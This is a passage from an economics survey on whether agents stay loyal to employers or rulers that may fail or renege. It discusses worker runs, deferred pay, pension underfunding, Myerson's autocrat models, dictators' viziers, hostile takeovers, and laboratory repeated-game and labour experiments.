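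Salmi's main result is that cooperation can survive even then, for any α below 1. Each partner cooperates for a long time, then begins to shirk at random as their own deadline approaches, with probabilities that keep the other just willing to work. As the risk of the partnership ending in any one round becomes small, the partners' average earnings approach those of full cooperation. At α = 1, each knows the other's deadline, and cooperation unravels completely.

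She concludes that organisations facing big changes may do better to tell employees privately than publicly. A guard who hears a rumour from one manager is unsure what her colleagues know, whereas a notice on the gate tells everyone and lets them know that the others have read it. The result shows only that such cooperation is possible. It assumes that partners see everything the other does and randomise with exactly the right probabilities, which would be hard for people on a night shift.

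### When many agents can leave at once

Loyalty can also collapse without a deadline if each agent's prospects depend on whether the others stay. Hoffmann and Vladimirov model this as a worker run. After joining, the workers learn something about the firm's prospects that the firm can't write into a contract, and they simultaneously decide whether to stay to the end or take another job. Anyone who leaves forfeits all deferred pay.

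Suppose two guards can each get a job elsewhere worth 100. Each will receive a bonus of 200 if the firm survives, and its chance of surviving is 60% if both stay and 40% if only one does. The bonus is worth 120 to a guard who expects the other to stay and 80 to one who expects the other to leave. Both staying and both leaving are therefore stable outcomes, although both guards would be better off staying. Hoffmann and Vladimirov show that a run is possible whenever pay beats the outside job if the others stay but not if they leave. Even a good firm can suffer a run if its workers expect each other to leave.

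Raising both bonuses to 255 would prevent the run, since even a guard left alone would expect to earn 102 by staying. But it would cost the firm 510 if both stayed and it survived. It would be cheaper to guarantee each guard slightly more than 100 whatever happens, so that neither has to guess what the other will do.

Pay that rises when others leave offsets the fall in the firm's chances of survival. The firm could promise 170 each if both guards stay and 255 to a guard who stays alone. Her bonus is worth 102 either way, so again her choice doesn't depend on whether her colleague stays, and the firm pays 340 instead of 510 if both stay. Shares that workers forfeit on leaving have the same effect automatically. In the earlier example with 100 shares, the remaining worker's larger stake makes up for a fall of up to a quarter in the firm's value.

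The firm can also pay its workers differently from one another. Hoffmann and Vladimirov imagine Alice and Bob, who each want $100,000 from a firm with only $100,000 of safe cash. If the firm splits the cash, each risks the other leaving and wants compensation for that risk. If it guarantees Alice the whole sum, she stays regardless, and Bob can accept pay that depends on success because he knows she will be there.

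All of this relies on cash the firm will have even if its project fails, and total fixed pay can't exceed that amount. A firm close to failure has little such cash, so it has to rely more on pay tied to its success when that success is most in doubt.

Deferred pay added to the trouble at Credit Suisse. Press reports from 2021, cited in an earlier version of Hoffmann and Vladimirov's paper, said that the bank's shares had fallen by 16% while those of its main rivals had risen. Many staff were waiting for pay in those shares, so they now forfeited less by leaving. Those who stayed gained a larger stake when colleagues left, but this can't have helped much, because in a big bank one person's forfeited shares add almost nothing to anyone else's holding. A bonus pool for a single division would have had more effect.

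The same reports describe senior bankers as furious because their divisions had been heading for a record quarter before the losses elsewhere. The model does not include anger, which may have driven some of the departures.

### A reason to save the principal

So far the agent could affect the principal's survival only by leaving. If her work also affects it, a large promise that the principal has not yet paid gives her a reason to help it survive. This is the best argument against expecting loyalty to weaken as failure approaches.

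Ippolito (1986), in *Pensions, Economics and Public Policy*, used it to explain why many American firms set aside less money than they had promised in pensions, even though tax law favoured full funding. In one of his examples, funding only half the pension of a worker 15 years from retirement costs more than 25% of its value in extra tax. Ippolito's explanation is that the shortfall restrained unions. Once shareholders have paid for specialised machinery, a union can push up wages until the firm eventually fails. But if the firm fails, the workers lose the unfunded part of their pensions. The plan doesn't pay if

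(1 − F) × P ≥ extra pay per year × years until the firm fails

where P is the pension and F is the share of it that the firm has funded. With a pension of 100,000 and 40% funding, a worker would lose 60,000, which cancels out a rise of 5,000 a year for 12 years.

Ippolito notes that most underfunding was in plans covering unionised workers. This fits his theory but does not prove it, because firms short of cash would also have underfunded their plans. He argues that federal pension insurance, introduced in 1974, removed the restraint and gave some unions a reason to go ahead. Escrow would affect the guard similarly. She would still refuse the thief's money, because opening the gate would forfeit her bonus, but she would no longer mind if the firm failed for some other reason.

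A union can act as one, but a worker acting alone makes all of the extra effort and shares the benefit with everyone else. In a later article, *Bankruptcy and Workers*, Ippolito (2004) suggests that workers without a union may still frown on shirking when they all have something to lose, though he claims only that the effect there is "not zero".

A single agent will work harder to keep the firm alive only if the extra effort gains her more than it costs and she prefers staying to leaving. Suppose a guard's bonus is 10,000 and the firm has a 50% chance of surviving to pay it. By working much harder, at a cost to her of 300, she could raise that chance to 60%. This would add 1,000 to her expected bonus, so the effort is worth making if she stays. Staying is then worth 6,000 less the 300, or 5,700, compared with 5,000 without the extra effort. Her influence over the firm's survival therefore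 changes her decision to stay only if leaving is worth between 5,000 and 5,700 to her.

Suppose an employee will receive 10,000 if her firm survives, and working to save it costs her the equivalent of 300. If her effort raised the firm's chance of survival by one percentage point, it would add only 100 to what she expects to receive, so she wouldn't bother. Most people in large firms are in this position. If the firm's chance were 10% even with her best efforts, she would expect at most 1,000 and would leave for any better offer. The urge to save the firm should therefore be strongest among a few important people in the middle of a decline, when the outcome is still open.

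The argument has more force against betrayal than against leaving. Suppose the theft would cut the firm's chance of survival from 50% to 20%, and the employer has a one-in-four chance of finding out who opened the gate. If the theft didn't affect the firm's survival, she would lose a quarter of her expected bonus of 5,000, or 1,250. With the lower chance of survival, her expected bonus falls to 1,500, a loss of 3,500, because she is paid only if the firm survives and nobody identifies her. An agent whose betrayal could bring down the principal therefore stands to lose part of her expected bonus even if nobody would ever catch her.

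Other things weaken the effect. Ippolito calculates that a cautious worker with no other retirement savings would value an uninsured pension with a 20% risk of loss at 64% of its full value, rather than its expected value of 80%. The stakes also vary with age. Under an insured pension plan, workers in mid-career can lose more than two years' pay if the firm fails, while newcomers and those about to retire lose little. An older worker has little reason to prevent damage if the promised money will no longer be at risk when the damage shows.

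In *Employees, Pensions, and Governance in Chapter 11*, a comment on that article, Skeel (2004) writes that the employees most likely to leave a bankrupt firm are those who can find work elsewhere. Firms in bankruptcy often promise them bonuses for staying. These bonuses are controversial, partly because some lawyers doubt that the executives of a failing firm have other offers. Skeel defends the bonuses and particularly values those that reward a quick reorganisation, because managers on an ordinary salary have a reason to prolong the proceedings.

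## Whether a principal that survives will keep its promises

A firm can survive its crisis and still cheat the people who stayed. Suppose the guard turns down every bribe, the firm recovers, and her 10,000 bonus falls due. The earlier calculation assumed that a safe employer needs her as much as an endangered one does. Better prospects therefore made the employer more willing to pay, because it could expect more months of her service. But if thieves no longer threaten the warehouse, or many people now want her job, the firm can afford the bonus but has no selfish reason to pay it.

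A leader who has just won power has a clear temptation to break his promises to his followers. He needed them most before he had the means to pay them, and no court can now force him to pay.

### Promises made before a battle

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) models an island whose ruler collects a steady income. Challengers arrive at random, and the ruler must beat each one in battle or lose the island. Both sides rely on captains, and the side with more of them is more likely to win. Between battles the ruler doesn't need captains, because islanders obey whomever they all recognise as ruler.

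In Myerson's numerical example, taking the unit of time as a year, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, the interest rate is 5%, and each battle costs a captain the equivalent of 5. A side with n captains facing m has a chance of winning of

n^1.5 / (n^1.5 + m^1.5)

so a side with twice as many captains wins about 74% of the time.

An income of 1 a year that lasts until the next challenge is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.2), or 4, today. To a captain with an even chance of winning, each 1 of promised yearly pay is therefore worth 2, so he will fight only if he is promised at least 2.5 a year, enough to cover the 5 that the battle costs him. He can ignore what happens after the next challenge, because at that point he will again only just break even. If each side has 30 captains, the winner owes its own captains 75 a year and keeps 15.

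If the winner pays his captains, he keeps 15 a year and has an even chance of losing the island each time a challenger comes, so his position is worth 100. If he pays nobody, he keeps all 90 until the next challenger throws him out, which is worth 360. On the eve of a battle, however, having 30 captains is worth 50 to him and having none is worth nothing. He therefore gains by making the promise before the battle and breaking it afterwards.

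Whether anyone believes him depends on what the captains can do about it. Myerson compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What happens if the leader cheats one captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute leader | Only that captain leaves | 12 captains |
| Weak court | All the captains leave, but he rules until the next challenge | 16 captains |
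| Strong court | All the captains leave, and a challenger attacks at once | 38 captains |

An absolute leader answers to nobody. If cheating had no consequences, he would pay no one and no one would join him, so Myerson assumes that a cheated captain can withdraw, though the other captains don't find out. The leader then keeps only as many captains as he privately wants, and each one adds only a little to his chance of winning a battle that may be years away. Against 30 rivals, an absolute leader who had signed up 30 captains at 2.5 each would want to drop to about 21, even with a battle coming. Captains who can't see the payroll must suspect this, and because a smaller army is less likely to win, they would demand more pay than he has promised.

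If the leader could replace a cheated captain at no cost, he would have no reason to pay any of them. Myerson's remedy is an advance. In the example, each recruit gets five years' pay before fighting, so it is expensive for the leader to recruit more people than he means to keep. An advance does little to hold an agent's loyalty, as the guard's case showed, but here it gives the agent some evidence that the principal means to keep him.

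In a weak court the captains meet regularly, so they all learn when the leader has cheated one of them. Even a captain's absence can alert the others. But a leader who cheats still keeps his full revenue of 90 until the next challenger arrives, so he will keep his promises only if honest rule is worth at least 360 to him. Against 16 rivals, honest rule is just worth that much if he has about 26 captains, who win two battles in three and cost him a little over half his revenue. Against 30 rivals, honest rule is worth at most about 109, whatever the size of his army, so nobody will follow him.

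A leader with a weak court also becomes less believable as he becomes more secure. If he faces a challenger every five years, he can credibly promise at most 80% of his revenue, and less if he might lose. If he faces one every 50 years, the limit is about 29%. So h can fall because the principal has become safer, as well as through the fall in s considered earlier.

Under a strong court, a leader who cheats no longer has comfortable years before he is defeated. He then gains nothing by cheating, so a position worth 100 is enough to make him keep his promises. This also benefits the leader, because it lets him raise an army.

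Finally, Myerson asks how large an army a new leader would choose if he could bargain with his followers before the fight. In the example, a leader facing 30 rival captains does best with 30 of his own, so no leader wants to renegotiate. Myerson calls this outcome *negotiation-proof*. Leaders with strong courts reach it, and an absolute leader or one with a weak court can't recruit anybody against armies of that size. So competition favours leaders whose supporters can remove them, whether or not anyone set out to limit power. The result holds unless army size matters unrealistically little in battle.

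### The winner nobody can remove

The strong court works because the captains can still bring the leader down after he has won. If winning leaves a principal's agents unable to bring it down, the principal is like the leader who can cheat without penalty, and in the model such a principal should never have found helpers.

Some rulers have abused their own courtiers and kept power by sowing enough suspicion to stop them acting together. Myerson names Ivan the Terrible and Stalin. He treats such tyrannies as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged what they were joining, and thinks the secure privileges of the Soviet elite after Stalin's death are closer to the normal pattern. He may be right about regimes in general, but early supporters still risk joining an exception. The model implies that they should be suspicious of anyone who might become unremovable, but it can't be used to determine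 whether a particular leader is such a person.

Captains need a place to meet and tell each other how the leader has treated them. Myerson argues that a clandestine organisation such as al-Qaeda may depend on a secure base because leaders who can't gather their activists can't build the trust that costly efforts require. Guards who work alone on separate sites and have never met are more like the captains of an absolute leader. The court also protects only people whom its members regard as their own, so a leader can cheat an outsider without alarming anybody who matters to him, and a hired guard may well be an outsider.

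Rulers also have trouble keeping their promises to senior officials. Myerson (2015) argues in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy* that a prince can deter governors from rebellion and corruption most cheaply by deferring their rewards, up to the largest debt they trust him to pay. But he can also sell a vacant governorship, so he profits by dismissing a governor he owes a great deal. An employer who holds a worker's bond has the same temptation to steal it, and Myerson again concludes that some institution has to monitor the dismissals.

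Courts don't solve the problem if the ruler isn't bound by them. *Endogenous Enforcement Institutions* (Aldashev and Zanarone, 2014) argues that better enforcement of private contracts does little good where the ruler can seize the proceeds. Its data on former colonies fit this, since better courts went with more foreign investment and higher income only where rulers faced enough constraints. But comparing whole countries is a rough test, and it doesn't directly show how rulers treat their own agents.

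### Able servants and loyal ones

Myerson's captains all have the same information about the odds. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) is instead about a dictator's chief minister, or vizier, who may know better than the dictator which plots will succeed. The dictator can reward or punish the vizier only if the dictator survives.

Suppose that half of all plots will succeed if the vizier joins them, and the other half will fail whatever he does. A successful plotter pays him 150. If a plot he has joined fails, the dictator executes him, which he counts as a loss of 400. Staying loyal defeats the plot and earns him 100. A vizier who can't tell the plots apart would lose 125 on average by joining one, so he stays loyal. A clever vizier can tell them apart, so he joins the plots that will succeed and reports the others.

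Harsher punishment doesn't help, because the clever vizier only joins plots that leave nobody to punish him. He would behave the same way if the loss from execution were 4,000. A reward above 150 would keep him loyal, but the dictator would have to pay it after the danger had passed, and the vizier has the reasons Myerson gives to doubt the dictator's promise.

A vizier who can't judge plots is therefore safer for the ruler, though not completely safe. With these numbers, even that vizier will join plots once more than ten in eleven would succeed. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak ones, give up competence to get loyalty, and so end up surrounded by mediocre people. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two called the model a "toy model", useful for a rough idea but poor for precise forecasts.

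In a later model, Egorov and Sonin add repression, which reduces the threats to a ruler but raises what he stands to lose if he falls. He therefore puts even more weight on loyalty, and nobody competent is left to stop him from making a disastrous decision.

*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* gives another reason to fear competent agents. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little motive to save the ruler, even if it would never stage a coup. Such an army is loyal only when a movement threatens the whole elite. The guard is in a similar position if a new owner would obviously keep her on. Her rent then doesn't depend on her employer's survival, so the better she is at her job, the less she loses if her employer fails.

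### What only the principal knows

A principal usually knows more about its own plans than its agents do. Fahn and Klein (2019), in *Relational Contracts with Private Information on the Future Value of the Relationship*, study a firm that learns its prospects for the next period before it pays this period's bonus. The workers never learn them. Under Levin's limit on credible promises, poor prospects reduce the bonus that workers can expect, so the firm has a reason to claim poor prospects when they are good.

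If the firm learns its prospects before the work is done, it also has a reason to exaggerate them, because workers then try harder for a bonus that it doesn't intend to pay. It may therefore overstate its prospects early in the year and understate them at the end.

In Fahn and Klein's analysis, a firm can't prove its honesty by paying the workers extra whenever it announces bad news, because the payment costs a liar and an honest firm the same. Cutting back on work does distinguish them, because a liar gives up more profit. Suppose that a guard's shift costs the firm 100 and is worth 120 in bad times and 200 in good times. If the firm has to drop a shift whenever it claims that times are bad, an honest firm loses 20 and one that lies in good times loses 100.

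The best arrangement can require the firm to cut work by more than its prospects justify. When each period's prospects are unrelated to the last, the extra cut lasts one period, and when they persist, it fades gradually. Fahn and Klein offer this as an explanation for why firms often do badly just after cutting staff and recover later. The usual explanation is that the remaining workers feel betrayed and then get over it. The pattern fits both explanations, so it can't settle which is right.

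The model can still help the guard judge what an employer says about its finances. An employer that says it is too poor to pay bonuses but keeps every shift running has given up nothing to make its claim believable.

The agent can learn less from the contract itself. In Halac's model, a principal with good alternatives pretends to need the agent and then refuses to pay. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* shows that no opening offer can fully expose this pretence, because any generous contract a committed principal would offer to prove its commitment is even more attractive to one that plans never to pay the bonus. When the principal sets the terms, the agent finds out only when payment falls due. Bonuses may start small and grow with the agent's confidence, and the risk of default can grow with them. *Revealing the Value of Relationships*, a simplified two-period version,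 finds that when both sides care enough about the future, the agent learns the truth only if the principal has bargaining power and sometimes breaks its word.

Even a broken promise can be hard to recognise. A 2008 draft of *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* reports that many bankers quit First Boston after a second year of bonuses below what they thought the bank had led them to expect. Its parent, Credit Suisse, replied that performance had been lower and that bonuses were supposed to follow the bank's results. The economist Robert Gibbons has suggested that the supposed misunderstanding may have been a pretext. The junk-bond market had collapsed and bankers who specialised in mergers had become less valuable, so the bank had less to lose by disappointing them.

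The draft also cites evidence that firms adjust their accounts to suit the audience. Firms with many unwritten obligations to workers tend to choose accounting methods that raise reported profits, whereas American steel companies in the 1980s reported significantly lower profits in years when they negotiated with unions. The steel study allowed for differences in cash flow, but profits may differ in negotiating years for other reasons.

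### When somebody else inherits the promise

A principal can also survive in name while the people who made its promises leave. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and usually replaces them.

Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, argue that the buyer's profit often comes from breaking the firm's unwritten promises to its workers. Shareholders benefit from managers who feel bound by such promises, because workers will then accept deferred pay. When that pay falls due, the shareholders would gain from breaking the promise, but the managers they chose won't do it. A raider is willing to because he never made the promise, and he can cut the pay of senior staff and use the savings to cover the premium he paid for the shares. The paper's main example is Carl Icahn's takeover of the airline TWA, in which Shleifer and Summers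 estimated that the unions lost more in wages than the shareholders gained in premium.

Such takeovers move money from workers to shareholders, but on their account the wider damage is that workers elsewhere see this and stop trusting deferred pay. Even an employer with scrupulous managers then has an h below 1. Suppose the guard's managers would never cheat her, but each month there is a 1% chance that a buyer will take over and end her premium. At s = 0.98, her future rent of 100 a month falls in value from 3,256 to about 2,430.

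Gokhale, Groshen and Neumark (1995), in *Do Hostile Takeovers Reduce Extramarginal Wage Payments?*, tested Shleifer and Summers's claim on wage data from individual firms. Extramarginal payments are the part of a wage above what the worker's current output would justify, and they should include deferred pay. They found evidence that these payments to long-serving workers fell after hostile takeovers, as Shleifer and Summers would expect.

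The finding may also have a more charitable explanation, that the old managers had been overpaying senior staff and the new ones stopped. Without a written agreement, it is hard to tell whether high senior pay was an overpayment or deferred pay for earlier work. Workers who had counted on the money lose it either way, but if the buyer was only correcting a mistake, the cuts give workers at well-run firms no reason to distrust their own employers.

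Workers do seem to worry that a firm that survives won't keep its promises. According to Halac, when staff at Eastman Kodak became anxious about constant restructuring and a possible takeover, the company introduced a formal plan that guaranteed severance pay and other benefits. According to its staff newspaper, the aim was to remove an uncertainty that "demoralizes and demotivates employees". Kodak's managers could vouch for their own intentions, but they needed a written guarantee to bind their successors.

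## Laboratory experiments on games and jobs that end

Kodak's workers could only guess how likely a takeover was. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the odds that a game or job will end, tell participants what they are, and record what people do. Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, which pairs of people play on computers for small sums of money. A few give people a short paid job and let them choose how hard to work.

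### A roll of the die against a fixed number of rounds

People tend to cooperate more in longer games, perhaps because they value the rounds still to come or because they have more time to build trust. *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* (Dal Bó, 2002) separated these two explanations by comparing games of the same average length, some with a known last round and some without.

Dal Bó's 390 subjects were undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, somebody rolled a four-sided die in front of the room after each round to decide whether the pairs played on. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters. In the other sessions, a game lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths those chances produce. Nobody met the same partner twice, and Dal Bó arranged the pairs so that nothing a player did could influence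 a later partner.

Each session used one of two sets of payoffs. In the first, two players who both cooperated earned 65 points each, and two who both betrayed earned 35 each. In the second, these payoffs were 75 and 45. In both, a player who betrayed a cooperator got 100 points and left the cooperator with 10. At 200 points to the dollar, betraying a cooperator instead of cooperating gained a player 17.5 cents in that round under the first set and 12.5 cents under the second. Players went home with about $19 on average.

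After the first three games at each setting, when they were still learning, people cooperated in 9% of their choices if another round was impossible, 27% if the chance of another round was one half, and 38% if it was three quarters. In games of exactly one, two and four rounds, the rates were about 10%, 10% and 21%. The table shows the two longest settings round by round.

| Share of choices that were cooperative | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
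|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-in-four chance of another round | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

In the last round of the four-round game, people cooperated about as rarely as people who met only once. They also cooperated less from the first round, so some of them probably anticipated the last round. Still, about a third of first-round choices were cooperative, although backward induction predicts no cooperation in that game.

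In the die games, a player in round four faces the same chance of another round as a player in round one, yet cooperation fell from 46% to 35%, and then to between 25% and 32% from the sixth round on. Betrayals earlier in the same game probably caused the decline. The guard's loyalty calculation treats every month as identical, so it would not capture this effect.

With the first set of payoffs, a player who betrays gains 35 points now and loses 30 in every later round, so cooperation can last only if the chance of another round is at least 35/65, or 54%. With the second set, the gain is 25 and the threshold is 25/55, or 45%. When the chance was one half, between the two thresholds, both players cooperated in 19% of rounds with the second set and only 3% with the first. When it was three quarters, above both thresholds, they did so in 26% of rounds with the second set and 21% with the first.

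People therefore responded to roughly the quantity that matters in the theory. But clearing the threshold only makes cooperation possible. Even with a three-quarters chance of another round, both players betrayed in nearly half of all rounds. Earlier experiments had found even weaker effects. In one by Palfrey and Rosenthal, which Dal Bó describes, contributions to a common fund rose from 29% when players met once to only 40% when they had a nine-in-ten chance of meeting again.

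Economics students cooperated less than other students when the number of rounds was fixed. In the four-round games, they cooperated in 14% of choices and other students in 24%. When each round had a three-in-four chance of being followed by another, the difference was too small to be reliable. Economics students may have learned the unravelling argument in class, or people who like such arguments may choose economics.

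The die imitates the survival probability s well, except that players kept every point they had already earned, so they lost only future rounds when the game ended. Dal Bó's results are therefore evidence about the guard's rent but not her bonus. The experiment also differs from a failing firm in that the odds stayed constant, nobody could change them, and everyone could see the die.

### How people learn to get out first

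By the 1990s, experiments with a fixed last round had produced contradictory results. Selten and Stoecker had people play 25 games of ten rounds each, and found that players planned to betray earlier as they gained experience, on average in round 9.2 in the 13th game and round 7.4 in the 25th. Andreoni and Miller, also using ten rounds, found that the first betrayal came later with practice, moving from before round two to after round five.

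Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed the raw data from five earlier experiments with a total of 340 subjects, then ran a larger experiment at New York University. They conclude that players learn two things at once.

Beginners switch between cooperating and betraying, sometimes for no visible reason. With practice, most settle on what the paper calls a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate as long as the partner does until some chosen round, and betray from then on. Early rounds become more cooperative as the stray betrayals disappear, but each player also tries to betray just before the partner does, so the chosen round gets earlier. Average cooperation over all rounds can therefore rise or fall, depending on which change is faster.

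In the new experiment, two players who both cooperated earned 51 units each in a round, and two who both betrayed earned 39 each. In the "easy" version, a player who betrayed a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the "difficult" version, the betrayer got 87 and the cooperator got 5. Games lasted four or eight rounds, and everyone knew the length. Each person played 20 or 30 games with randomly chosen partners and earned between $12 and $35 in total.

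The pattern is clearest in the easy eight-round game, where 57% of play fitted a threshold strategy in the first game and 89% in the last. Among pairs who got through the first round, the most common point of breakdown came one round earlier for every ten games played.

| Version | Confidence in the partner that makes cooperating worthwhile | Cooperation, first game | Cooperation, 30th game | Round one, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
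|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 32% | 7% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 36% | 33% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 28% | 20% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 48% | 52% | 88% | 3% |

The second column comes from comparing a plan to cooperate until the partner betrays with a plan to betray from the start. In the easy four-round game with a cooperative partner, cooperating throughout earns 4 × 51, or 204, and betraying from the start earns 63 + 3 × 39, or 180, so cooperating earns 24 more. With a partner who always betrays, trying cooperation once earns 17 less, because the first round pays 22 instead of 39. Cooperation is therefore worth trying if the chance of a cooperative partner is above 17/(17 + 24), or 41%.

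In the difficult four-round game both plans earn 204 against a cooperative partner, so even complete trust gives a player no reason to cooperate.

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating in the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game required the same confidence in the other player. In the first 15 games, the first-round cooperation rate was 49% in both. Later it was 57% in the longer game and 45% in the shorter, but the difference was not statistically reliable. If long games sustained cooperation because people can't reason backward through so many rounds, as many researchers had assumed, the eight-round game should have had more cooperation at the start. Length therefore seems to matter mainly because players in a longer game have more to lose. For the guard, this suggests giving more weight to the money still to come than to the number of months left.

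The first-game column is probably the better guide to her behavior. Few of her employers have failed, and beginners cooperated at fairly similar rates in three of the four versions. Cooperation in the difficult four-round game fell to 7% only with practice, which someone who lives on short contracts has had.

Cooperation may unravel faster between groups than between individuals. Kagel and McGee had pairs of people discuss and make each player's decisions together, and Embrey and colleagues report that these teams betrayed earlier than individuals, though cooperation never vanished. The teams tried to betray one round before their opponents and didn't consider that the opponents might be planning the same. This oversight would also explain why betrayal moves earlier by one round at a time instead of going straight to the first round. But players can also predict their partners fairly well.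 In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do, and found that the answers were generally accurate and differed between games with a fixed end and games without one.

### People who never betray first

Thirty games take about an hour and a half, which may be too short to show where the unravelling stops. Embrey and colleagues therefore fitted a learning model to each of their players and simulated 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80%, though it was still slowly falling. In the other three versions it soon fell below 10%. Removing the most cooperative players from the simulation sped up the decline only slightly.

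Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied play over a longer period. They recruited 94 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, to play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty consecutive weekdays. For several days the first betrayal came in earlier and earlier rounds, then largely stopped moving. About 40% of the players kept cooperating for as long as their partner did, although the others regularly took advantage of them.

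A summary of the experiment on the website Decision Science News reports that the players earned 84% of the most they could have made together. It also describes simulations in which cooperation collapsed when there were too few of these steady cooperators. This conflicts with the simulations by Embrey and colleagues, in which cooperative players had only a small part.

The 400 games that people played are better evidence of how long cooperation lasts than a model's predictions for 1,000 games, based on 30 that were played. The two experiments also differed in payoffs and length. The 400-game experiment had only 94 players, so someone who played every game would have met each of the others about four times. The players were anonymous, but they could learn that a fair share of the group was trustworthy, and workers can learn the same about their colleagues.

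The steady cooperators might have been calculating, as Kreps and his colleagues described, or they might simply have disliked betraying people. Andreoni and Miller told some subjects that they had an even chance of facing a computer program, which would start by cooperating and then copy its opponent's last move. Cooperation was highest in that group, so people do respond to the chance that the other side is reliably cooperative. *Facing the Grim Truth* reports an experiment in which subjects played robots that they knew would punish a single betrayal for ever, so they had only to work out whether the chance of another round made cooperation profitable. Some made mistakes, and others leaned towards cooperating whether or not it was profitable. The paper links the mistakes to differences in reasoning ability, and the leaning towards cooperation to differences in personality.

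Both explanations have some support, and they predict different behavior toward a failing employer. People who cooperate out of calculation stop near the end, while those who dislike betrayal may not stop at all. But 40% would be a poor estimate of how many guards would refuse a thief in the firm's last month, because cooperating in these games cost players only a few cents a round, and the thief is offering 1,000.

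### Jobs with a last period

In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player hires the other. Huck, Seltzer and Wallace (2004), in *Deferred Compensation and Gift Exchange*, had some subjects play firms, which offered wages, and others play workers, who chose how much effort to supply, in a job lasting three periods. The theory predicts that the worker will produce output without pay in the first period and collect a wage in the third without producing anything. That final wage serves the same purpose as Lang's pension.

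Participants playing workers chose the effort that was best for them, given the wages on offer, in about 70% of cases. Higher wages in future periods led them to work much harder in the present. Those playing firms often hesitated to defer pay, but learned over time that doing so was profitable.

Workers in the experiment also put in some effort that self-interest can't explain. They worked harder when a person offered more than the theory called for, but not when a computer made similar offers. If this holds outside the laboratory, promised pay would motivate people whoever promises it, while gratitude would depend on there being somebody to be grateful to. The computer only generated wage offers, so the result gives little guidance on an AI system that writes to its workers and thanks them.

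Huck, Seltzer and Wallace (2011), in *Deferred Compensation in Multiperiod Labor Contracts*, compared four versions of such a job. In the first, the firm commits in advance to the whole wage schedule, so the honouring probability h is 1 unless the firm dismisses the worker.

In the second treatment, the firm makes no commitment and, like the guard's employer, would gain by keeping the final payment. In the third, the firm can still cheat, but it can also build a reputation for paying deferred wages, which is worth nothing once the session ends. In the fourth, a computer sets the wages, which removes gratitude and resentment as motives and leaves only the financial incentive.

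People trust unenforceable promises more than backward induction predicts. Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2007) let principals choose between two kinds of contract. One imposed a fine if a random check found that the agent had done less than agreed. The other replaced the fine with a bonus for good work, which the principal announced but was free not to pay. Principals overwhelmingly chose the bonus, which produced more effort and higher profits than the fine. The usual explanation is that enough people are fair-minded to make the promise worth something. A worker with no record to judge by may therefore start with an h well above zero.

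In a laboratory experiment, Salmon, Macpherson and Prasad (2014, *Deferred compensation vs. efficiency wages*) found that effort mostly followed the theory, except that workers on efficiency wages worked harder than they needed to. Deferred pay was cheaper than efficiency wages, as predicted, but only slightly. This matters to a principal whose survival is in doubt, because goodwill towards a generous employer, unlike deferred pay, rests partly on money already received. However, Gneezy and List (2006) argue that in real jobs the extra effort people give in return for high pay can wear off very quickly.

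*Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004) reports a longer experiment, in which firms and workers traded for 15 periods. A firm had to pay the wage it offered, but nobody could enforce the effort it asked for. In one version everyone kept the same identification number, so a firm could return to a worker who had performed well. In another the numbers changed every period, so firms could not recognize workers they had hired before.

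Where people could recognise one another, many formed lasting relationships, with generous wages and high effort from the beginning. Firms that got poor work didn't renew the relationship. Effort was much lower among strangers. In the lasting relationships, effort dropped in the final period, when firms could no longer threaten not to renew. Brown, Falk and Fehr explain the pattern much as Kreps and his colleagues would, by arguing that selfish workers imitate fair-minded ones until the end is close.

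That drop is the closest result in these experiments to the guard's last month, but it comes from a case in which the end was certain and the wage was safe. Other participants played the firms and might cheat a worker where the rules allowed it, but they couldn't run out of money because the laboratory supplied the cash and paid everyone. Workers also didn't pass up other jobs by staying to the last period, whereas the guard does if she waits to see whether the firm survives until spring, and the better jobs may be gone by then.

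## Records of firms close to failure

Employees can lose income by staying with a failing firm to the end. Baghai and colleagues cite research by Graham and others that found significant wage losses among people who were still with a firm when it went bankrupt.

Nobody tells agents when the firm will fail, so they have to estimate its survival probability s. Job seekers, at least, seem to do this fairly well. Brown and Matsa (2012), in *Boarding a Sinking Ship*, report survey evidence that job seekers' impressions of firms' finances matched the firms' accounts and the price of insuring against their default.

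### Who leaves first

It's unclear whether the ablest workers would leave first. They may see trouble coming earlier, and outsiders may blame them more if the firm fails. But they also find new jobs more quickly, so waiting is safer for them.

Baghai and colleagues compared 2,448 Swedish firms that filed for bankruptcy or reorganisation between 2003 and 2011 with the same number of firms that didn't. They matched each failing firm with one from the same broad industry that was similar in size, debt, profitability, average pay and staff skills five years before the filing. Half of the failing firms had 18 employees or fewer.

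Baghai and colleagues measure talent using the enlistment tests that Sweden required young men to take until 2009. Each man received a score from one to nine for reasoning. A psychologist then interviewed him and gave a second score for traits such as persistence and willingness to take responsibility. Baghai and colleagues add the two scores and count a man as top talent if his total is in the top 5% at his firm or, in a small firm, if nobody scored higher. This measure leaves out women, but a second one based on wages, which includes them, gave similar results.

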